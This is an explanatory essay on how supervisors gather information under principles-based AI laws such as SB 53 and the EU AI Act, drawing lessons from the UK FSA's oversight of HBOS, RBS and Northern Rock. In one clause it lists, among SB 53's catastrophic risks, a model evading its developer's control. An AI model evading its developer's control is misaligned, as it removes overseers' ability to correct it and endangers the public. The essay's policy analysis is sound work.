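# How Regulators Learn of Problems Under Principles-Based AI Laws: Incident Reports, Transparency Reports and Whistleblowers

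## Why laws written as principles depend on what supervisors can see

Principles-based regulation states broad duties or outcomes and leaves firms to decide how to meet them. Financial regulators relied on it heavily before the 2008 crisis, and lawmakers have since applied it to the companies that train the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act has largely worked this way for such models since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has done so since January 2026.

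A company's staff know how they tested a model and what went wrong with it. The supervisor, the public body that checks whether the company meets its duties, starts out knowing much less. Under both laws, it learns mostly from the documents developers publish, the incident reports they file, and disclosures by their employees.

### A rule and a principle

A detailed rule specifies the required conduct in advance. For example, SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models above a set computing threshold) to report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. An official can check compliance by comparing the date of discovery with the date of the report.

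A law written as a principle sets an aim without specifying how to meet it. Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". An official can check whether a company met a deadline by comparing two dates, but to judge whether it has met this duty, the official has to find out which risks the company looked for, how hard it tested, what the tests found and who decided the safeguards were good enough. It also helps to know what competitors do, because it is hard to judge whether safeguards are good enough by looking at one company alone.

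The difference is one of degree, because even the 15-day rule depends on the company's own records for the date of discovery. But an official can apply the rule once they have that date, whereas they can do almost nothing with only a company's assurance that it "mitigates systemic risks".

Legal theorists have long distinguished rules from principles, and *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) briefly summarizes their work. For Ronald Dworkin, rules apply in an all-or-nothing way, while principles carry weight, so someone has to weigh them. John Braithwaite's work shows that lawmakers need principles because a precise rule can cover conduct it should leave alone or miss conduct it should cover. Both errors are easy to make when regulating AI. A statute that named a particular safety test in 2024 would probably have been out of date within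 a year or two.

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, argues that high-level principles adapt better than rules and suit regulators who are unsure what conduct to require, but give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce. It still recommends starting with principles, provided that regulators closely oversee how developers comply and governments urgently build the capacity to do so. Without close oversight, each company is left to judge its own compliance. The study expects the approach to become more rule-based over time.

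### Whom the two laws cover, and what they ask

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as those involving expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human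 oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and the security of unreleased models, but the developer decides what to say about them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators shortly before the Act passed, called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. Each company therefore turns the principle into its own rules. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A vague framework is easier to obey than an exacting one, so a supervisor who wants to know whether the public is safe has to judge the quality of the framework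 as well as the company's obedience to it.

Two California state bodies do most of the supervising under SB 53. Cal OES receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. Only the Attorney General can bring civil actions, according to Fine in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with the same components, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

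The European threshold is a tenth of California's. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, once its training computation passes 10^25 operations. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, the provider then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Systemic risk is also broader than California's catastrophic risk. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

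Providers must assess and mitigate these risks, evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Companies that stay outside the Code, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other adequate means.

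The Commission supervises all this through its AI Office. Its powers to investigate and to fine began on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission reports that the office was already holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during the preceding year, and that it regards these talks as its first tool of choice. European supervision thus includes continuing contact that SB 53's text does not provide for, though the Commission's short description does not show how often the two sides meet or how much providers reveal.

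*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026) argues that officials cannot independently determine what systems a company runs internally, what those systems can do or how staff use them, and concludes that information flows outward "only when companies choose to disclose". That overstates the problem as of late 2026, because SB 53 makes several disclosures compulsory and the AI Office can now demand documents. The paper's point about jurisdiction is stronger. Whether a law covers a company at all can depend on how much computing power went into a model, and the company is the one that knows. California's legislature evidently saw this problem. In SB 53 it asked the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending updates to the definitions, whether outsiders could verify who falls within them.

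### The argument for "trust but verify"

California chose this design deliberately. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill with mandatory safety testing and yearly outside audits, and asked a group of academics and policy experts for a better foundation. The group responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed three months later. In November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restated the reasoning as a guide to implementing the law.

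One argument for principles is that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so a state that dictated safety methods would be instructing people who know more than it does. But the companies kept much of that knowledge to themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index on which 14 major developers scored, on average, 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about their mitigations and 15% for openness about what happened once their models were in use.

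Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts too soon may entrench policies that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The California report illustrates the danger of waiting with the history of the internet, whose engineers designed its first protocols for a small and trusting community. In 1988 a student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses behind it outlasted the scandal. Together, the two reports favour an early law that commits the state to as little as possible about which tests and safeguards are right, and a duty to disclose fits that description. But the Carnegie paper predicts that early decisions about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports will shape California's practice for years.

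If companies must publish their methods and report their failures, lawmakers can also use that evidence to write the next law. Under SB 53, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, with the companies' names removed.

Neither report proposes relying on trust alone. Bommasani and colleagues discuss at length the tobacco manufacturers, who confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while funding public doubt about it, and the oil companies, whose internal forecasts of global warming proved largely accurate. They conclude from both histories that transparency is necessary but not sufficient, and that independent parties must check what companies claim.

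SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking their work. According to the Assembly committee, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by deleting a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Large developers must still describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors took part. Even the Carnegie analysis concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Newsom appears to agree. An executive order of 18 September 2026 directed state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors who would work inside the companies (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

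The argument also conflates using information to write better laws with using it to prevent harm. A report that arrives three months after a disaster is still good evidence for the next statute, but it did nothing for the people the disaster hurt. A disclosure law can therefore help lawmakers learn without preventing harm, and judging whether it does both requires checking when the supervisor found out.

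### Warning time, and four questions for any channel

Warning time is the time between a supervisor learning of a problem and the harm. It is positive when the supervisor learns first and negative when the harm comes first. For a channel that runs through the company, it has a simple form:

warning time = date of harm − (date the company discovers the problem + days it takes to report)

Suppose a flaw causes harm on 20 March. If the company found the flaw on 20 February and told the supervisor nine days later, on 1 March, the warning time is 19 days. If the company discovers the flaw only through the harm and then takes the full 15 days SB 53 allows, the supervisor hears on 4 April and the warning time is minus 15 days, even though the company met its deadline. Shorter deadlines would reduce the time a company takes to report a flaw, but not the time it takes to discover one. A company that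 takes six months to notice a problem will have a very negative warning time under any deadline.

Warning time measures how a channel performed in a given case. Knowing what triggers the channel and who decides to use it helps predict how it will perform. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers one. A company's managers and lawyers judge whether an event fits the legal definition of an incident, while a worried employee decides more or less alone whether to report, with their job at risk.

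A supervisor also needs to know whether anyone can check what a developer reports. Officials at their desks can confirm a model's release date, but not a claim that testing found little danger. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an honest and reasonable mistake can stay in the public record without breaking the law.

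Even an honest company cannot disclose a problem it has not noticed. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the value of developers' transparency is limited by what developers know, and they judge developers alone "simply inadequate" to understand the technology's risks in full. Some reports can reach regulators without going through the company. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, though the office has a duty to review only the reports that come from developers. In Europe, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider.

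### Why three channels can be worth less than they seem

This last question matters most when a supervisor uses several channels at once. Suppose 1,000 safety problems arise at AI developers in a year, and each of three channels catches half of them. If the channels are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the probability that all three miss a given problem is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Together they catch 875 problems, or 87.5%, compared with 500 for any one channel alone.

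Now suppose that all three channels work only after the company has noticed the problem, and that companies notice 400 of every 1,000 problems. The channels still catch 87.5% of those 400, or 350, but none of the other 600. The combined rate is therefore 35%.

Adding a fourth channel of the same kind raises the figure only to 37.5%, and adding more can never raise it above 40%. Two other changes would do far more. If companies noticed 80% of their problems, the original three channels would catch 70%. If the supervisor instead added a channel, such as direct inspection of company records, that caught half of all problems whether or not the company had noticed them, the total would rise from 35% to 67.5%.

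Outsiders can also easily overlook this kind of dependence. In the second case, each channel alone catches 20% of all problems. An analyst who measured those three rates correctly but assumed the channels were independent would calculate a combined rate of 48.8%, well above the true 35%.

Real channels will fall somewhere between the two cases. An engineer may see a fault that managers have missed or dismissed, and can then alert the authorities to something the company does not officially know. How much a whistleblower channel adds to a company's own reports depends largely on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

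## How close supervision informed regulators in principles-based finance

Financial regulators who worked from principles supervised companies directly rather than waiting for them to publish documents or report accidents. The best-documented case is the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which oversaw banks, insurers and brokers until 2013. Its rulebook began with eleven short Principles for Businesses, and its staff stayed in regular contact with each large firm to see how it was meeting them. Two of the country's biggest banks, the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS, failed in autumn 2008. Official inquiries later examined the FSA's records on both, so it is possible to trace how its staff learned about a large firm and how much of their information came from the firm itself.

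### Returns, risk assessments and meetings

The most routine source was the regulatory return, in which a bank periodically reported figures such as its capital and its liquidity (its ability to pay what it owed on time). A central department monitored the returns and told the bank's supervisors about breaches and other signs of risk. In the 2011 report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland*, the FSA's board judged this arrangement flawed because supervisors who heard only about exceptions paid less attention to the amount and quality of a bank's capital. The FSA's successors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), found a similar weakness in the supervision of HBOS. According to their report, *The failure of HBOS plc*, the returns contained little about the quality of a bank's loans, and the training for new supervisors did not emphasize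 reading financial data.

Supervisors got a fuller picture from a periodic risk assessment known as ARROW, the Advanced Risk-Responsive Operating Framework. An archived chapter of the FSA's Handbook, the PRA's *The FSA's approach to supervision*, lists the steps. Staff estimated a firm's impact, meaning the damage to markets and customers if something went wrong there. They then estimated the probability of trouble from the firm's strategy, finances, customers, internal controls and management. Impact multiplied by probability gave a measure of risk, and riskier firms were supposed to get more attention. A panel of colleagues checked the grading for some firms. The FSA then sent the firm a letter describing the risks it saw and a list of actions to reduce them, called the risk mitigation programme.

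These assessments could identify a problem years in advance. In January 2004, more than four and a half years before HBOS failed, the FSA wrote to the bank that its ambitious growth put it out of line with its peers. Supervisors wanted better controls over its fast-growing portfolio of commercial property loans and a plan to secure stable funding. The FCA and PRA regard this as a reasonable early account of the risks that eventually brought the bank down.

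The FSA acted on what it knew. It raised HBOS's required capital ratio from 9% to 9.5% and commissioned the accountants PwC to review the bank's risk management. PwC concluded that the systems generally worked well. In December 2004, after HBOS had also made some progress on its controls, the FSA removed the extra requirement. Its letter that month did not mention funding, because HBOS had by then diversified its borrowing.

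The next full assessment was due in December 2006, but staff shortages and other delays pushed it back. The FSA carried out only a desk-based review in June 2006 and did not send another full letter until April 2008, three years and four months after the previous one and seven months after the run on Northern Rock.

Between letters, the FSA relied on meetings, under an approach it called "close and continuous" supervision. A team would typically see a large firm's chief executive once a year and the heads of its control functions monthly or quarterly. HBOS had more than 400 scheduled meetings with the FSA between January 2005 and autumn 2008, or about two a week, compared with an average of 204 for its peers. It had more mainly because its divisions operated separately and the team had to meet each of them. The files suggest about 380 further meetings, including visits by specialists.

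Despite that much contact, the supervisors did not fully grasp what was in the bank's loan book. They spent most of those meetings hearing managers describe the business, and the FSA did not expect them to challenge a firm's strategy or analyse its figures independently. John Tiner, its chief executive from 2003 to 2007, told the HBOS inquiry that it would have been "quite exceptional" for FSA specialists to go into individual loan files. He considered that the job of the bank's board, and thought the FSA's job was to check that the board did it.

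### Powers to look behind the managers' account

The FSA could check what managers told it. Section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allowed it to demand information and documents from a firm, and section 398 made it an offence to knowingly or recklessly give the FSA materially false information. Its staff could also inspect firms on site.

Section 166 went further and let the FSA require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert such as an accountant, actuary or lawyer. The firm usually nominated the expert, subject to the FSA's approval. The expert could spend weeks testing systems that a small supervision team had no time to examine, and could find faults that the firm's own managers had missed. Of all the FSA's tools, this one probably depended least on the firm noticing its own problems.

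The FSA seldom used its power to commission a skilled person's report. Across all the firms it regulated, it commissioned 19 reports in 2004/05, 17 in 2005/06 and 18 in 2006/07. Its policy told supervisors to consider whether the firm was cooperating, whether similar issues had come up before and whether the cost was proportionate. Both the FSA and firms came to see these reports as a step towards enforcement, so supervisors mostly sent experts where they already had a specific worry. After the crisis began, the number of reports rose to 29 in 2007/08, 56 in 2008/09 and 88 in 2009/10.

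More skilled person's reports would not necessarily have saved HBOS. PwC wrote one on the bank's risk management in 2004, and it reassured the FSA even though HBOS was heading for failure.

### Principle 11 and the duty to speak first

The FSA also required firms to volunteer information. Under Principle 11, they had to deal with their regulators in an open and cooperative way and disclose "anything relating to the firm of which the FSA would reasonably expect notice". Because the test was what the regulator would reasonably expect, a firm could breach the duty by keeping quiet about something that no rule mentioned, even if its managers sincerely thought the matter did not concern the FSA.

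Chapter 15 of the Handbook's supervision manual, known as SUP 15, made the duty more specific. The PRA's *Notifications to the FSA* (2009) preserves the April 2009 text. A firm had to notify the FSA immediately if it had information reasonably suggesting that one of several serious matters "has occurred, may have occurred or may occur in the foreseeable future". These matters included anything that could seriously harm the firm's customers, its reputation, other firms or the financial system. The firm had to weigh how likely a possible future event was against how bad it would be. SB 53's 15-day period, by comparison, begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident.

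The guidance on Principle 11 added matters that need not involve wrongdoing, such as a new type of product, a major outsourcing contract or a business expansion that could change the firm's risk profile. It also covered significant failures in systems or controls. The FSA expected firms to raise such matters early, "before making any internal or external commitments", when supervisors could still influence a firm's plans.

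The insurer Prudential's attempt in early 2010 to buy AIA, the Asian subsidiary of the American insurer AIG, shows how the duty worked. The purchase was clearly an expansion that could change Prudential's risk profile, so Prudential had to notify the FSA even though nothing had gone wrong. In its findings on Prudential's chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, the FSA concluded that the firm should have discussed the plan with it by 11 February. According to the FSA's announcement of the penalties, Prudential did so only after the news had leaked to the media on 27 February.

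Prudential and the FSA held a detailed meeting only weeks before news of the deal came out, but Prudential had not told the FSA about it, according to the Associated Press' *UK regulator fines Prudential for failing to inform watchdog of acquisition plans* (2015). The FSA found that Thiam's worry about leaks had materially influenced his view of when to tell the regulator, according to the law firm Milbank's *FSA Fines Prudential and Publicly Censures its CEO* (2013).

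The takeover collapsed when the companies could not agree on a price, so it could not harm Prudential's customers. The FSA still fined the group £30 million in March 2013. Its *Final Notice* (2013) attributes £16 million of that to the breach of Principle 11. Milbank's lawyers observed that earlier cases under the principle had mostly involved small brokers or advisers who submitted incorrect reports. That could mean that large firms were usually candid, or that the FSA rarely found out when they were not.

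The FSA's successor, the FCA, repeats the duty in almost the same words in its current Handbook, and in 2026 it issued guidance that widens the circumstances in which firms should consider notifying it about compensation for customers, according to GRIP's *FCA updates guidance on when to make a notification*.

### Why principles need conversation

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, wrote about the FSA's approach both when it was most popular and after the crisis had discredited it. Her *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) contrasts a one-day deadline for carrying out smaller orders with a principle that a firm must treat its customers fairly. A firm can meet the deadline without asking anyone what it means, but to be confident that it is treating customers fairly, it has to talk with the regulator until they agree on what fairness means.

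Black describes principles-based regulation in practice as a "dense network of 'regulatory conversations'", in which regulators, firms and others repeatedly discuss what a principle is for and how it applies to particular cases. A firm that has to guess what a principle requires takes on what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk that the regulator will later disagree. If the regulator punishes every wrong guess, firms will demand precise rules, and the principles will gradually turn into a rulebook.

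Not every law containing principles comes with dialogue. Black distinguishes what is in the rulebook from how officials behave, and points out that a regulator can have either principles or conversations without the other. Black claims that the full version, with both, works only with close engagement and mutual trust. Black acknowledges that this argument is circular, because principles can help to build trust but don't work unless a good deal of it already exists.

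In one of Black's examples, five traders at Citigroup in London used a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days and closed at least one. They broke no specific rule, because nobody had imagined the strategy, but the FSA fined Citigroup £4 million for breaching two principles and made it give up £9.96 million in profits. The principles allowed the FSA to punish this unforeseen conduct but did not alert it beforehand.

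A regulator can discuss with a firm what a principle means and still not know whether the firm is meeting it. Without writing any new rules, the FSA used an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly to persuade firms to review how they designed and sold financial products. But *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) found it unclear how the FSA would measure whether firms had achieved the outcomes it wanted. The FSA's chairman at the time expected the approach to bring "intensified reliance" on firms' senior managers.

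After the crisis, Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, repeated the account of regulatory conversations and added that consultants and advisers often take part, but consumers rarely do. A regulator can therefore spend a lot of time in these conversations and still hear mainly from firms and the people they pay. Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, concluded that principles are risky without "an effective regulatory presence" to reinforce them.

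### Examiners who work inside the bank

The United States used a stronger form of close supervision for its largest banks. Agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve assigned each of these banks a team of examiners who worked on it all year, many from offices in its buildings. Smaller banks received a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months. Examiners sampled loan files, tested controls and gave each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5. They depended on the bank's records but decided for themselves which ones mattered.

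Economists have tested whether supervisors learn anything from this work that investors do not already know. Berger and Davies (1998) and Krainer and Lopez (2001) found that share prices respond when supposedly secret ratings change, which suggests that the ratings contain information new to the market. DeYoung, Flannery, Lang and Sorescu compared examination ratings with the prices of bonds issued by banks' parent companies and found that examiners uncovered useful information that bond prices reflected only after a delay.

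In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) tested supervisors' confidential assessments of large US bank holding companies against bond ratings and stock-market indicators. Supervisors and bond-rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other. But supervisors were generally worse than the markets at predicting how a bank's performance would change, except when their assessment was based on a recent on-site inspection.

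That exception matters for judging the FSA, because its methods resembled the weaker kind of assessment. At HBOS it worked largely from documents and meetings, and its full reviews were years apart. The comparison is imperfect, since a supervisor may be trying to prevent a rare collapse rather than forecast next year's earnings. Still, the study suggests that a supervisor's advantage comes from recent, direct inspection, not from a standing relationship with a firm.

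It is harder to establish whether closer attention makes banks safer, because supervisors look hardest at the banks that worry them. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser addressed this by matching the largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts and got less attention. Records of supervisors' working time show that the largest banks in each district get extra attention, even allowing for their size, complexity and risk. A bank near the top of one district would rank much lower in another that has more big banks.

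The closely watched banks held safer loans, had less volatile results and suffered less in industry downturns, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is probably the best evidence that close supervision changes outcomes, though it doesn't show how. Examiners may have found problems early, or managers may have taken fewer risks because they knew they were being watched.

### What it costs, and the danger of getting too close

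Continuous supervision takes many staff, and the FSA had few for each bank. In January 2005, the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff supervised HBOS, and about two of them covered its insurance business and joint ventures. The equivalent of about 4.5 supervised RBS in August 2007, when it was pursuing the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO that contributed to RBS's downfall. The FSA's annual budget for ongoing regulation rose from £284.9 million in 2005/06 to £361.6 million in 2008/09, but it also had to oversee tens of thousands of smaller firms.

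When the FSA concentrated on the biggest banks, other firms had less contact with it. It conducted 936 ARROW assessments in 2002, 427 in 2006 and just over 200 in 2008, according to figures in Sinclair's *FSA Arrow visits down 80% since 2002*.

The FSA was under political pressure to keep the teams small. In May 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained that heavy-handed supervision was holding back innovation. The FSA's chairman wrote back to reassure him, citing as evidence of restraint that only six people supervised HSBC. The FSA's board later called that level of staffing severely deficient. Some of the FSA's leaders also feared that supervisors who questioned a bank's strategy would become "shadow directors", people who in effect help run the company. Tiner recalled hearing FSA board members warn about this almost every day.

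A supervisor who spends years with a firm may also come to trust it too much. From 2006 the FSA offered a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision to well-run firms that were open with it. It considered HBOS unusually open, partly because the bank shared so much management information. That year it cut the outstanding items on the bank's risk mitigation programme from 20 to eight. Many of the items it removed became topics for regular meetings, without formal deadlines, and progress on them appears to have slowed. Some of the same problems reappeared in the FSA's letter of April 2008. RBS also received a dividend, which the FSA confirmed in a letter of 25 October 2007. The next month the FSA put the bank on its watchlist because of risks from the ABN AMRO takeover.

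In both cases the FSA treated openness as a reason to check less, although an open firm can still be mistaken about its own risks.

Personal ties are a more familiar worry. Between 2005 and 2008, a manager and another member of the FSA's HBOS team left to join the bank, and the director responsible for supervising major retail groups joined one of the bank's risk committees after he retired. The FCA and PRA do not claim that these moves affected anyone's decisions. The FSA's practice was to take staff off a supervision team as soon as they resigned to join the firm they supervised.

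Rotating staff is the usual remedy when supervisors get too close to a firm, but the HBOS team already had too much turnover. It had four managers in less than four years, and only one of the seven people on the wider team in January 2005 was still there in June 2006. The FCA and PRA concluded that this turnover, together with patchy records, made supervisors less likely to notice when an issue had come up before.

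## What supervisors missed at Northern Rock and saw at Silicon Valley Bank

The FSA met HBOS hundreds of times and still misjudged it. It rarely met Northern Rock, a smaller bank that failed a year earlier, and overlooked the basic weakness in how that bank funded itself. By contrast, supervisors at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in California in March 2023, had recorded many of the bank's problems before it failed.

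### A mortgage bank that depended on short-term borrowing

Northern Rock began as a building society, a lender owned by its customers, and later became a bank. It paid for its growth mainly by borrowing from other banks and investors (wholesale funding) rather than by attracting savings. It became the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender, according to a US embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

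A mortgage can run for 25 years, but much of this borrowing was short-term, so the bank had to keep renewing it. If lenders all stopped lending at once, the bank would run out of cash even if every homeowner was still paying on time.

In August 2007 losses on risky American mortgages made banks reluctant to lend to one another, and on 9 August some markets closed. At 8.30 pm on 13 September the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. By the next morning customers were queuing outside branches to withdraw their savings. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* of January 2008 describes this as the first British bank run since Victorian times.

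The run stopped only after the government guaranteed the bank's deposits. According to the National Audit Office (2009), the guarantees eventually covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The Treasury Committee mainly blamed the directors, whose business model it called reckless, but it also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

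### Eight meetings in 31 months

In October 2007 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive since that summer, asked its internal auditors to find out what had gone wrong. They examined the period from January 2005 to 9 August 2007 and published a summary in March 2008.

The most important decision in that period came in February 2006, when an FSA panel considered the bank's risk assessment. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reports that the bank's supervisors proposed another full review in two years, but the FSA's managers chose three. The next review was therefore not due until early 2009, well over a year after the run. Sants later told MPs that this gap was inadequate (Accountancy Age, *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*).

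The panel made its decision without any serious financial analysis, because the FSA did not require supervisors to provide it. The auditors thought such analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin profit margins and reliance on wholesale funding, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The finance director's coming retirement was one of the few matters the review singled out for continuing attention.

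According to *The blame game* (Moore, 2008), the FSA held only eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock in the 31 months that the auditors examined. Five of the eight took place on a single day, and two were telephone calls. There were none in 2005, one in 2006 and seven in the part of 2007 that the auditors covered, when the five largest retail banks averaged 43. Northern Rock was also the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme.

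It is hard to tell what the supervisors learned from these meetings. Five of them took place on 30 April 2007, and the auditors found agendas for all five but a typed record of only part of one. The team also failed to enter new risks in the FSA's database as the bank's business grew riskier in 2006 and 2007. Pollock notes that those entries might have prompted questions from more senior staff.

Until June 2006, a department that mainly supervised insurers was responsible for Northern Rock. The bank then passed to a team whose only other firm was an insurance group, and it was not grouped with other banks until February 2007. Three successive heads of department were responsible for it, and none met its senior management. The FSA had also cut 20 posts in four years from the department that oversaw big banks, even though that department's workload had grown.

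### Five weeks, when the remedy needed months

The best estimate is that the FSA had about five weeks' warning before queues formed at Northern Rock on 14 September, though no single date marks when it understood the danger. MPA's *FSA admits Northern Rock lessons* reports that Sants told MPs the FSA had rated the bank's failure as a low probability. The estimate assumes that the FSA grasped the problem on 9 August, the day the markets closed, which was 36 days before the queues formed. FSA officials had also visited the bank in July to question its stress tests, which estimate how it would cope in a crisis. Counting from that visit would give between six and eleven weeks, but officials could doubt the stress tests without expecting the bank to run out of cash.

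That is a positive number, but it was of little use, because a warning has to leave enough time for the remedy. To become safer, Northern Rock had to attract more savings, lend less or arrange longer-term borrowing, all of which would probably have taken many months in calm markets. Once the markets had closed, the authorities could do little except prepare a rescue, and the Treasury Committee found that they did not prepare it adequately.

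The FSA could have had much more time. At the February 2006 review, about 19 months before the run, Northern Rock was already planning to grow quickly on borrowed money. Supervisors could have spotted the risk without uncovering a secret if they had compared the bank's funding with that of its competitors and asked what would happen if its lenders stopped lending.

The FSA was at least partly aware of the problems. *FSA blasted over Northern Rock "failure"* reports that the FSA admitted there had been clear warning signals before the run, and that MPs criticised it for failing to get the bank's board to act on them. The internal auditors also criticised supervisors for not following up rigorously when changing markets exposed the weakness in the bank's business model. So the FSA failed at Northern Rock mostly because it didn't know about the problems, or at least didn't understand them, and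 partly because it didn't act.

Investors did no better with the information they had. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told MPs that the cost of insuring against a bank's default should have risen by spring 2007, given how fast credit had grown and what people already knew about American mortgages. Instead it kept falling and reached roughly its lowest level ever around June, according to the Treasury Committee's report *Banking Crisis* (2009).

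### The turn to intensive supervision

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) first treated Northern Rock as a case of sound methods badly applied. When it announced the audit's findings in March 2008, it confirmed its support for principles-based regulation and promised a "supervisory enhancement programme". Each high-impact firm would have a minimum number of supervisors, and a new group of specialists would regularly check that those supervisors were following procedures. The FSA also introduced two compulsory annual meetings for each of these firms, one with senior managers about strategy and one with the firm's external auditors. Firms had to supply internal papers for these meetings, including board reports, according to Compliance Monitor's *Enhanced supervision now business as usual*.

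RBS and HBOS failed that autumn, and by the following spring the FSA's leaders were questioning its methods. In a speech on 12 March 2009, Sants promised a more "intrusive and direct" style. Supervisors would "make judgments on the judgments of senior management" instead of relying only on observable facts, and would step in if they expected a decision to end badly. Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* reproduces much of the speech, including Sants's remark that "People should be very frightened of the FSA."

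*The Turner Review* (2009), published the same month, explained the new approach. The maximum gap between full reviews of a high-impact firm fell from three years to two. Supervisors had previously concentrated on a bank's systems and reporting lines, and would now ask whether its business model was sustainable. They would collect far more data on liquidity and compare each firm with its competitors. The FSA planned to hire 280 more staff, which Sants said would increase its supervisory capacity by 30%.

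The FSA also began to test whether candidates for senior jobs at banks were competent. Previously it had mainly checked their honesty and left the firms to judge their competence. It had refused four of about 51,700 applications for approval since December 2001, and applicants had withdrawn another 75 after it looked into them more closely.

When FSA staff examined banks' balance sheets in detail during the rescues of 2008 and 2009, they found that banks were valuing similar assets very differently. They could learn this only by comparing banks, since each bank's figures might have looked reasonable alone.

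Frequent reports can show supervisors how fast a bank is running short of cash, but they don't fix the shortage. Rod Kent, the former chairman of the mortgage lender Bradford & Bingley, told MPs that the FSA's supervision had changed sharply from October 2007 and that the bank often had to report to it every day, especially on liquidity. Bradford & Bingley still failed in September 2008.

Turner decided against copying the American practice of placing examiners inside banks. One US agency kept more than 30 staff on site at a bank the size of Citibank, whereas a major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after the reforms, none of them permanently on site. Yet the US had been no better at preventing failures, and Canada, whose methods were closer to Britain's, had come through the crisis fairly well. Spain, which used intensive examination, had also done well up to then. The comparison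 is weak evidence against examiners because it covers only four countries that differed in many other ways, but it suggests that more supervisors would not have been enough.

### Did the principles fail, or the supervision?

There is good evidence that supervision lapsed at Northern Rock. The FSA's internal auditors put the bank at the extreme end of the firms they compared and found that its supervision did not reflect the FSA's usual practice. Rosemary Hilary, who led the internal audit division, supported the general framework and thought the problem was mainly how staff had applied it.

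But this explanation doesn't work for the banks that failed next. Turner described the supervision of HBOS to MPs as the "competent execution" of a mistaken philosophy. He also said a colleague believed that the FSA had supervised Northern Rock badly, but that perfect supervision of the same kind would have made almost no difference to the wider crisis.

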